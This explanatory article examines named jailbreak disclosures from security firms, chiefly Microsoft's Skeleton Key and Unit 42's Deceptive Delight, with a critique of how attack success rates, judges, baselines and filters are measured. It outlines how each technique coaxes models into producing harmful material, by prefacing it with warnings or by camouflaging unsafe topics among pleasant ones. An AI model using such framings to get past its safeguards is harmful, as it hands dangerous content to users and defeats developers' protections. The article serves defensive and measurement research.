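# Security firms' named jailbreak disclosures: Skeleton Key, Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and their successors

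## What a jailbreak disclosure reports

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Users of ChatGPT were sharing jailbreaks soon after its launch, and academic researchers have since published dozens of techniques. In 2024 security firms, most of which sell security products, began publishing jailbreaks under names they chose themselves, including Skeleton Key, Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge. They often included figures for how well each one worked on commercial models from several developers. The main result in these disclosures is usually a percentage, which depends on many things besides the technique.

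### Two layers of protection

Developers protect a chatbot in two layers. Once a model can produce text, its developer trains it further to refuse dangerous requests. The developer also adds content filters, separate systems that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI models that only sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on one of the company's recent models, lists the two layers as "post-trained model refusals" and "system level safety classifiers". OpenAI also added classifiers to its GPT-5.6 models that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. The think tank CNAS pointed out in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that, with filters in place, a harmful request has to get past several machine-learning systems rather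 than one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless. A request that gets slightly past such a filter is therefore still likely to be harmless, but the filters also block some ordinary programming work.

Readers of a success rate need to know which layers of protection were running during the test. Testers can sometimes switch off the filters, or reach the model by a route that has none, and the result then measures only the model's trained refusals. For *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, instead typed prompts into 17 public products as a customer would, with whatever protection each product had. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but a 70%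 success rate measured without filters does not predict how often the attack would work in the product a customer uses.

### One message or several

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions that get around its limits. The user supplies those instructions in a jailbreak, while in other prompt injections they may come from a web page or document that the model reads. The definition follows a draft international standard, which also states that nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely.

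A single-turn jailbreak fits in one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads over several messages in one conversation. Those messages may be harmful only in combination, so a filter that checks each one separately can miss the jailbreak. If a measurement counts a whole conversation as one attempt, that attempt includes several chances for the attacker to adjust. A benchmark made of single messages, such as the first release from Goel and colleagues, cannot test a multi-turn technique at all.

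### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR. Unit 42 defines it as a plain fraction:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Before testers can calculate a success rate, they have to decide which requests to make, how many attempts to allow, who or what judges the answers, what threshold to set for success, whether the filters are on, and what baseline to compare the result with.

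The "harmful" requests used to test jailbreaks vary in how harmful they are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the 160 requests behind one large comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests had succeeded without a jailbreak, and in some categories 80% to 94% had. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, the researchers found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two would not break it. When a model complies with requests like these, the attack success rate (ASR) rises even though no harm has occurred.

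The number of attempts can affect a reported success rate as much as the technique does. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts succeeds, so more attempts raise the rate even when each attempt is no more effective. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, for which the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts.

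Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published result, in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while its rival had only one. The researchers then sent 160 plain requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. On 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Unit 42's fraction avoids this particular inflation because one success in 25 attempts counts as 4% rather than as a successful request.

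A jailbreak's reported success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. People can read them, but at scale testers use software, which ranges from a search for refusal phrases to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight known jailbreaks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to an LLM judge. The scores differed because many answers merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The researchers found this in 31 of the 50 answers they read from one model. The LLM judge was more lenient than the classifier on a technique that wraps requests in layered fiction, scoring it at 37.3% compared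 with the classifier's zero.

Judges can also rank models wrongly, which matters because named disclosures often compare several developers' products. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both produce harmful content in exactly half of all cases, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured rates of harmful content are 60% and 46%.

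LLM judges typically return a grade, and the tester picks the grade at which an answer becomes a success. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a judge grades 100 answers from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Kind of answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 18 |
| 2 | Evasive, nothing usable | 12 |
| 3 | On the subject, but general | 40 |
| 4 | Specific in parts | 19 |
| 5 | Specific and complete | 11 |

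The same answers give an ASR of 70% if success starts at grade 3 and 30% if it starts at grade 4. The difference is the 40 answers graded 3, which stay on the subject without saying much. A developer whose policy rules out the subject altogether would count them as safeguard failures, but someone worried about practical help to criminals probably would not.

The baseline is the success rate when testers make the same requests plainly. An ASR of 70% means little if the model already answered 60% of the plain requests. MLCommons built its benchmark around the difference between plain requests and attacks, using the same judge for both. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it reported that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them received lower grades. A fair baseline also allows each plain request as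 many attempts as the attack had. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2 once each, their LLM judge found no successes, but half of the requests succeeded at least once when they made each one 100 times.

A firm can also choose which version of its technique to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that a single rate generally describes the attacker's best configuration. That rate may overstate how well the typical variant works. It may also understate the model's exposure, since other variants can get the model to answer requests that the best one does not.

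### Percentage points and relative change

Rises from 10% to 70% and from 1% to 7% are both sevenfold, but the first is 60 percentage points and the second only 6. Writers can make a result look larger by choosing which of the two measures to report.

In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain of 32.5 percentage points, or 55% in relative terms. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative drop of 79%. The change in percentage points is the same whether one counts refusals or non-refusals, so it is the safer figure for comparing an attack success rate (ASR) with its baseline.

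### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

An ASR is an average, so it doesn't show how widely a jailbreak works. A rate of 50% over ten kinds of harmful request could mean that half of the attempts succeed in every kind, or that the technique always works in five kinds and never in the other five. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unblocks a wide range of them. It has a separate category, minor jailbreaks, for those that get past the filter but reach only material that was very unlikely to be harmful. CNAS cites "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak, as universal because users could attach the same text to almost any request.

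Breadth is one axis of the severity rating that Anthropic has drafted with other companies. It became a political issue in June 2026. After the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

"Universal" in this sense describes the range of requests a technique unblocks, not the range of models it works on. A technique that works on several developers' models is said to transfer, even if it unblocks only one kind of request.

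### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has an established routine for publishing dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, and the maker prepares a fix. The finder publishes once the fix is out or an agreed period has ended, so the maker has time to act but cannot suppress the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point to the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has taken in reports, brokered fixes among the affected companies and helped to publish advisories afterwards. The embargo before publication traditionally lasts a few months. Stanley (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gives 90 days as the maximum for the large software projects whose vulnerability reports he coordinates.

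The routine works best when there is something definite to fix. A programmer can remove a conventional flaw by correcting particular code, and users get the fix when they install the new version. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. The boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses is an approximation learned from examples, as CNAS explains, and no approximation covers every case. Developers therefore respond with more training or a new filter, and the repair is partial. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

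People disagree about how far this undermines the analogy. Google has argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that disclosure programmes are unsuited to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

Disclosure is also harder when a jailbreak works on many developers' models, because the finder must reach them all and agree on a date. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore classed universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in one company's product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, two British government bodies listed attacks that transfer across models among the questions that still need research. The CERT Coordination Center has long experience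 with software flaws that affect many companies. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee observed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI lacked a comparable structure and that reporting was largely ad hoc. Many developers still offer no channel for reporting jailbreaks. A security firm whose technique works on several developers' models therefore decides largely for itself whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish.

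The best-known named disclosures came in this order:

- June 2024: Skeleton Key, from Microsoft, which both develops AI and sells security products
- October 2024: Deceptive Delight, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42
- December 2024: Bad Likert Judge, also from Unit 42
- April 2025: Policy Puppetry, from the AI security firm HiddenLayer
- June 2025: Echo Chamber, from the AI security firm NeuralTrust

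## Skeleton Key: Microsoft, June 2024

Skeleton Key is a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to put a warning in front of harmful material instead of refusing. Microsoft published it on its security blog on 26 June 2024, in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, and reported that it had worked on seven well-known models from six developers. The name refers to what Microsoft called the technique's "full bypass abilities". A user of Skeleton Key can ask for forbidden material outright, whereas many other jailbreaks need indirect or disguised requests.

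### Discovery and publication

Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, found the technique by accident. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), he recalled trying out Meta's new Llama 3 model one Sunday night. When it stopped refusing, he assumed that Meta had left a gap in its safety training. He then tested models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic by hand, and only GPT-4 showed much resistance. Some of the others did not comply at first, so he strengthened the wording until they did. The technique's results therefore partly reflect his adjustments for individual models.

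Russinovich presented the technique as "Master Key" at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024. He described it in more detail on the podcast, released on 19 June, a week before the blog post. Microsoft wrote that it had told the other affected developers before publication but gave no date, so it is unclear whether they knew of the technique before the talk and the podcast or only before the post.

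### The test of April and May 2024

The seven models were Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. Microsoft tested them in April and May 2024 with requests on subjects including explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from the warning. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details 'Skeleton Key' AI Jailbreak Technique* repeated that phrase without giving a success rate, because Microsoft had not published one.

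Microsoft also left out how many requests it made in each category, how many attempts it allowed, and who or what judged the answers. The only evidence of a baseline is a screenshot in which a model refuses one plain request before the jailbreak succeeds.

It is also unclear how many models Microsoft tested, because its list includes only those on which the jailbreak worked. Adding GPT-4 brings the total to eight, but Microsoft may have tested others that resisted, and it did not say whether it had tried its own Phi-3 models.

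The post labels Llama 3 and Gemini Pro "base" and the other five models "hosted", without defining either word. A base model is normally one not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, but the version of Llama 3 on the list had already received that training. Microsoft may have meant that it tested these two models without a surrounding product. If so, the seven tests did not all cover the same layers of protection.

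A claim that every model complied also hides differences in success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, includes results for a different attack that succeeded in 93% of single tries on GPT-3.5, under 5% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4. With repeated tries, the rate on Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 44%. A list of models vulnerable to that attack could include all three.

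### GPT-4's partial resistance

A chatbot application usually sends the model a system message, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave, and a user message, which the customer types. GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key in the user message but not in the system message. Customers of most chat products cannot write the system message, but programmers who connect to the model directly can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of the two was "successfully reducing attackers' ability to override behavior".

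Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but one model is weak evidence for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also receive system messages separately from user messages, and Skeleton Key worked on both. Separating them is evidently not enough to stop the attack, so if Microsoft is right, OpenAI must have trained GPT-4 to give system messages more weight than its other models do.

GPT-4's resistance may also have come from earlier testing and fixes. Russinovich told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that Microsoft's testers had found new ways to jailbreak GPT-4 every few days in early 2023, while OpenAI worked to close them. More than a year of such work could have made the model harder to jailbreak through user messages, regardless of how much weight it gave the system message. Microsoft reported no experiment that would separate the two explanations.

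The weakness in the system message was already known. *Jailbroken* (2023), an academic study of why safety training fails, had included a system-message attack from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, but noted that it fell outside the study's main concern, people using a model through a chat window. Microsoft continued to work on helping models tell valid system instructions from an attacker's. Its *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* (2024) describes "spotlighting", a group of prompting methods for this purpose.

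### Notices and filters

Press coverage included no reply from the developers Microsoft had notified. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* and Redmondmag's *Microsoft Finds Multiple AI Models Susceptible to 'Skeleton Key' Attacks* both relied on Microsoft's account. It is therefore unknown whether Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic or Cohere retrained a model or changed a filter in response.

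Microsoft's own main fix was Prompt Shields, a filter it used for the models it manages on Azure. The filter screens incoming messages for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft had announced it three months earlier, as *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024) reported. Prompt Shields was on by default for models that Azure hosted as a service. Customers could adjust its threshold, and Microsoft advised them to choose the strictest setting. Microsoft also changed the software behind its Copilot assistants but did not explain how.

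Microsoft told customers building their own applications to filter inputs and outputs, write system messages that forbid attempts to weaken the safeguards, and monitor for repeated abuse with a separate AI system that the attacker's instructions would not reach.

Filters of this kind don't change the model itself, so someone who runs Llama 3 on their own computer gets no protection from Azure's filters. Microsoft had handled Crescendo, an earlier jailbreak from its own researchers, in the same way. In early June 2024 it wrote that its safety filters now dealt with the problem but that AI models were still susceptible. Russinovich went further on the podcast, arguing that susceptibility to jailbreaks is inherent in the design of today's language models and "can't be fixed".

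### PyRIT

Microsoft also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, a free program for red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft (2024) had released the toolkit on 22 February. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) explain in *PyRIT* that the toolkit began as a set of one-off scripts and that Microsoft's red team has used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot and Phi-3.

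PyRIT automates the work that Russinovich had done by hand. The user chooses a target model and a type of attack. The program sends the messages, rewriting or translating them if asked, and stores every exchange. It then scores the answers with fixed rules, a conventional classifier or an LLM judge. For more complex attacks, a second language model writes the messages and revises them based on the target's replies. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4o writing the messages, and PyRIT completed the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password.

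The researchers write that ready-made attacks lower "the barrier to entry" for security researchers. These attacks also lower it for anyone else who downloads the program, although Skeleton Key was simple enough that an attacker hardly needed software.

PyRIT remains competitive with newer tools. *GreyZone* (2026) compared it with three others on 46 scenarios involving AI agents, running each scenario three times per tool. PyRIT had 35 verified successes in 138 runs (25%), level with two of the other tools and ahead of the third, which had 29. These results measure PyRIT as a whole, not Skeleton Key.

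PyRIT could have produced the figures missing from Microsoft's post. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used it to run Crescendo 20 times per model on each of ten harmful objectives, after checking that the models refused the same requests when asked directly. The researchers found that their LLM judges did not always follow the study's definition of success, so they manually carried out the five attacks they wanted to examine closely.

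### Later tests

Skeleton Key seems to have stopped working on some leading models while still having some effect on weaker ones, but the evidence is slight. Soon after the disclosure, TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* reported trying it on Gemini, which complied, and ChatGPT, which refused. The article does not identify the model behind either product, so ChatGPT may have refused because OpenAI had quickly fixed the problem or because it was running a different model from the ones Microsoft had tested.

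As of May 2026, the worked example in *Skeleton Key Attack (Single-Turn)*, part of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, showed an unnamed OpenAI model agreeing to the proposed change in its behaviour but then refusing the harmful request. Microsoft's original post had described such an agreement as the sign of a successful jailbreak, after which the model would comply. A judge that counted the agreement as a success would have wrongly scored this example as a jailbreak.

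Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* reports a small independent test of old jailbreaks on newer models. Skeleton Key succeeded in one of five attempts on a small Llama 3.2 model and two of five on a small DeepSeek model. The project also ran 64 scenarios, seven of them using Skeleton Key, on two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate was zero on GPT-5.2 Codex and close to zero on Claude, where a filter blocked 18 scenarios before they reached the model.

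Seven failures do not rule out a substantial success rate. A technique that worked 35% of the time would still fail seven independent attempts in a row about one time in 20. Failure First had also not yet run Skeleton Key as a conversation, which is how Microsoft described it, so the results may understate its effect.

The AI security firm Dreadnode reported a much higher figure. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout by combining automated attacks with different framings of the request. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time with no added framing and 100% of the time with either a "skeleton-key framing" or a role-play framing, so most of the success came from the automated attacks. Dheekonda had earlier worked on PyRIT at Microsoft.

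Dreadnode's scoring makes the 100% hard to interpret. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the results, and the overall success rate of 85% appears to include refusals. Dheekonda and colleagues report 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, which gives the 85%, but only 421 attacks, or 62%, ended in a full or partial jailbreak. The difference of 152 is exactly the number of findings they rated low in severity. If they counted successes the same way for each framing, the rates of 100% and 80% are both too high.

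### Microsoft as discloser and seller

When Microsoft disclosed Skeleton Key, it was selling access to some of the affected models through Azure, along with filters to protect them. The news site DailyAI called the research "in part, an opportunity to market" Azure's new safety features. There is some support for this in Microsoft's post, which ends with a section on building AI applications with Azure. That section recommends Prompt Shields, Azure's evaluation tools and two Microsoft security products, Purview and Defender for Cloud. The post's broader argument, that customers need protection outside the model, also gives them a reason to buy such products.

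There are reasonable replies to this criticism. Azure customers running these models needed to know which protection to switch on. Prompt Shields had launched three months before the post, and PyRIT is free and works with other companies' models. The disclosure was also awkward for Microsoft, which had to change Copilot and name two models from OpenAI, its close partner. DailyAI itself accepted that the jailbreak had exposed a real weakness, and TechRadar's result with Gemini supports that.

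Microsoft's commercial interest is therefore little reason to doubt that the jailbreak worked, but more reason to want evidence for the broader claims. In a short summary with the same title as the post, Microsoft wrote that the technique could subvert "platform safety systems" as well as a model's built-in safety. The post documents only attacks on models and recommends platform filters as a remedy. It does not report how often Skeleton Key got past Prompt Shields, so customers could not judge from it how well the filter would protect them.

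## Deceptive Delight: Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, October 2024

Microsoft named the models that Skeleton Key worked on but published no success rates. Four months later, Unit 42 published success rates for a jailbreak it called Deceptive Delight but did not name the models. The technique places an unsafe topic among pleasant ones and gets the model to write about all of them together, over two or three messages. Unit 42 reported that it succeeded in 64.6% of cases on average across eight models, compared with 5.8% for plain requests. The post's summary rounds the 64.6% to 65%.

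### The 8,000 cases

The researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". For each topic they prepared five versions of the attack, with different pleasant topics or a different number of them, and ran each version five times on each model:

40 topics × 5 versions × 5 repeats × 8 models = 8,000 cases

Unit 42 averaged over all of these instead of reporting only the best attempts or the best version, so its 64.6% is closer to the success rate of an ordinary attempt than many published rates are.

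An LLM judge scored each answer on harmfulness, or how unsafe the content was, and on quality, or how relevant and detailed it was on the unsafe topic. An attempt counted as successful if the answer scored at least 3 on both. The quality score makes the test stricter, because an answer that mentions the unsafe topic in one vague sentence should score below 3 on quality.

The post says the scales run from 1 to 5 in its summary but from 0 to 5 in its method section. Unit 42 defends its threshold of 3 as the "mid-point" of the scale, which is correct for a scale of 1 to 5, but 3 is slightly above the middle of a scale of 0 to 5. Unit 42 also charted the success rate at other thresholds. The rate was highest at 1 and 2 and much lower at 5, so a good share of the successes scored below 5 on at least one scale. Unit 42 warned that estimating a success rate is "inherently subjective" and depends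 on how one defines a jailbreak.

The post is less clear about which answer in a conversation counted. It gives the rate as achieved "within" three messages, which could mean that success at either the second or the third message was enough, or that only the third answer counted. The first reading gives the attacker an extra chance.

### Results

The technique raised the success rate by 58.8 percentage points, or about elevenfold. Unit 42 measured the baseline to confirm that most models would refuse plain requests on its topics, so the test partly required a low baseline. This strengthens the test, because the requests in some other tests often succeeded without a jailbreak. However, the post does not report how many times the researchers made each plain request.

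Success rates ranged from 48% to 80.6% across models, according to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers*. Models that answered more of the plain requests also tended to comply more often when the technique was used.

Success rates also varied by category. Unit 42 wrote that violence tended to have the highest rate on most models, while sexual content and hate had much lower ones. (The text description attached to the chart instead puts self-harm and "dangerous" at the top.) Unit 42 took the low rates as a sign that most models have stronger safeguards on sexual content and hate speech, but added that the differences might reflect the topics it had written or how its judge rated severity. With 40 topics in six categories, an even split would give each category six or seven, so one or two unusually easy topics could change a category's average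 a lot.

A third message raised the average harmfulness score by 21% and the average quality score by 33% over the second. These are relative increases in the scores, so an average of 3.0 on each scale, for example, would become about 3.6 for harmfulness and 4.0 for quality. A fourth message added little, and on some models the scores fell slightly. Unit 42 believes the conversation by then contains so much unsafe text that it triggers the model's safeguards, but it reported no experiment testing this.

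All these figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Unit 42 supported its choice of judge with other researchers' results, including those from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose LLM judge agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time. It did not report checking its own judge against human readers. If that judge also got 9.3% of answers wrong, the true success rate could be as low as 55.3% if every error counted a failed jailbreak as a success, or as high as 73.9% if every error counted a success as a failure.

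The judge may also have been less accurate on the jailbreak than on the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a judge's error rate can differ between techniques, which biases comparisons. Most answers to the plain requests were presumably refusals, which are easy to recognise. Deceptive Delight produces long answers that mix harmless and harmful text, and the judges that Nguyen and colleagues compared had disagreed sharply about harmful content inside fiction. Still, errors of this size could not account for a gap of 58.8 points.

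### How much 8,000 cases can show

A test of 8,000 cases sounds very precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a success rate p measured over n cases:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.646 and n = 8,000, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point either way. But the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and Unit 42 used each topic in 200 of them. If the jailbreak works on a model once for a given topic, it will probably work again when the researchers repeat the same messages, and it may also be more likely to work on other models for that topic.

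At the other extreme, all 200 answers on a topic would always agree. Each topic would then count as only one observation, so n would effectively be 40. The margin of error would grow to about 15 points, putting the true rate between 50% and 79%.

Unit 42's results rule out both extremes. Success rates ranged from 48% to 80.6% across models, but they would have been identical if all the answers on a topic agreed. The categories also differed in the same direction on model after model, which would not have happened if the topic made no difference. The true figure must therefore lie between 1 and 15 points.

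Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases, due to Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI testing. It divides the number of cases by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases per group, 200 in this test, and ρ measures how strongly answers within a group agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). Even modest agreement uses up most of the sample:

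| Agreement within a topic (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent cases | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 383 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 132 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 14.8 |

Nobody outside Unit 42 can calculate the real value of ρ, because that requires results for each topic and the post gives only averages. Miller shows that the correction can be large. It tripled the margin on one reading test in which many questions share a passage. Even with the full data, 40 topics would be rather few. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the customary minimum for this kind of correction, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard margins can fail when questions come in groups.

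Running each version 50 times instead of five would not have solved the problem. It would have produced 80,000 cases and an apparent margin of a third of a percentage point, but the cases would still have covered only 40 topics. All of these margins are also calculated as if Unit 42 had drawn its topics at random from all unsafe topics, but its researchers wrote them by hand.

The main result holds despite all this, since even 50% is far above 5.8%. The 32.6-point gap between the most and least vulnerable models also holds, because it exceeds the margin for a difference between two models, which is about 20 points under the worst assumption. Smaller gaps between models in the middle of the range could be due to chance.

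### The "attention span" explanation

Unit 42 attributes the technique's success to models' limited "attention span", which it defines as their capacity to process and keep track of a finite stretch of text. When safe and unsafe material appear together, a model may focus on the safe part and overlook the rest. The post presents this explanation as fact and cites no experiment for it.

The explanation is hard to believe as a claim about capacity, because the conversations consist of three short exchanges and models of the time could take in far more. ITPro's article on Deceptive Delight, *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models*, mentioned a jailbreak Anthropic had described that April, which relied on models reading hundreds of questions and answers at once. The explanation makes more sense as a claim about distraction, an idea earlier attacks had also used.

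The post's appendix comes closest to testing whether pleasant topics distract the model. If they do, adding more should distract it more. The success rate was 63.7% with one pleasant topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with more than two, and Unit 42 wrote that the differences were not significant. It attributed the decline after two topics to lower quality scores, because the answers contained less about the unsafe topic. Extra topics might make the model refuse less often while also writing less on each subject, so the results are compatible with distraction, but they are equally compatible with distraction having no effect.

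The experiment did not include a version with the same number of messages but no pleasant topics. As far as the post shows, the baseline consisted of single plain requests. Some of the 58.8-point difference could therefore come from spreading the request over several messages, or from asking indirectly, rather than from the pleasant topics.

Researchers can test an attention explanation directly in models whose internal workings are open to inspection. When such a model works out its next word, it assigns a weight, called attention, to each part of the preceding text. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the weight that four open models gave to a harmful request, with and without the text of a jailbreak around it. During one automated attack on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio between the two weights fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, although the amount of added text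 stayed the same. When the researchers altered the models to concentrate their attention more sharply, jailbreaks succeeded less often.

This partly supports the general idea that a jailbreak can draw a model's attention away from a harmful request. But Hu and colleagues did not test Deceptive Delight, and the attention they measured is not the capacity Unit 42 described. Unit 42 could have made similar measurements, since some of its eight models were open-source.

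A rival explanation, with evidence of its own, is that the model processes the harmful part as benign because of what surrounds it, rather than overlooking it. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Microsoft researchers studied Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards harmful material. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was treating a text as harmful or benign. They then gave the model its own harmful answer, together with varying amounts of the conversation that had produced it. The more of the conversation they included, the less of the answer the classifier marked as harmful.

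The Microsoft study examined only five conversations, on two versions of one small Llama model, and offers its account as a possible explanation. That account would fit Deceptive Delight at least as well as a short attention span does. Unit 42's subtitle, "Jailbreak LLMs Through Camouflage and Distraction", covers both ideas, and the firm's results favour neither.

### Testing without filters

Unit 42 turned off content filters for all its tests, saying it wanted to examine the models' built-in safeguards. The 64.6% success rate therefore applies to models without those filters. How well it reflects real use depends on where a customer gets the model.

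Almost no customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud could have reproduced the test on an OpenAI model. A November 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* states that the filters were on by default and that any customer could adjust their thresholds. Only "managed" customers could apply for approval to turn them off, and Microsoft was no longer adding customers to that group. Microsoft still required approval in 2026. Google's *Safety settings* states that Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default for programmers who connect to a model directly, because Google relies on the model's own training. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* dates this default to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model newer than Unit 42's test.

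Some protections cannot be switched off. Google, for example, always blocks certain material, such as content that endangers children. "Filters off" may therefore have meant slightly different things for different models in Unit 42's test, but readers cannot tell because Unit 42 did not name the models.

Unit 42 recommended filters as a defence but doubted how well they would work against this technique. Filters have to be fast, so they are less capable than the models they protect, and Unit 42 expected the pleasant topics to mislead them. It tested neither point in the post. The following year, in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, it reported running 123 known jailbreak prompts through the filters of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings. The input filters blocked 65 prompts on one platform, 112 on the second and 114 on the third. The third also blocked 131 of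 1,000 harmless prompts, while the other two blocked one and six.

If filters stopped Deceptive Delight at those rates, and were equally likely to stop successful and unsuccessful attempts, its 64.6% success rate would fall to somewhere between 5% and 30%. This is only an illustration, because the 123 prompts were all single messages, and a technique that spreads an unsafe topic over a conversation may well get through more often. Still, the success rate in a finished product could be much lower than the one Unit 42 published.

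### Unnamed models

The post calls its targets Model 1 to Model 8. Unit 42 said it withheld the names because it could not test every model and did not want to "cast any false impression on any AI provider". The decision is reasonable. Naming the models would make their developers look worse than the many Unit 42 never tested, and a ranking based on one unchecked judge could easily be wrong.

Because Unit 42 did not name the models it tested, a company choosing between two chatbots cannot tell from the post on which model the jailbreak worked in 48% of cases and on which in 80.6%. Customers of the affected developers do not learn that they are affected. Outsiders can repeat the method, but if they get a different result, they cannot tell whether Unit 42 made a mistake, the developer fixed the problem or they tested another model. Journalists cannot ask the developers for a reply, and nobody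 can later check whether a new version does better. Microsoft listed the models on which it tested Skeleton Key, so readers could try the attack themselves, as TechRadar did with Gemini. Unit 42 did name its target when it later tried Deceptive Delight on a model from DeepSeek.

Because Unit 42 did not name the eight models, readers also cannot tell whether the developers were warned. Unit 42 reported sharing its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information to protect their customers, but its post does not mention telling the models' developers.

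### In the trade press

Three trade publications covered the disclosure, and they differed considerably in how much of the test they described:

| | Filters off | Baseline of 5.8% | Models unnamed | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC Media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ITPro | No | Yes | No | No |
| SecurityWeek | No | No | Yes | No |

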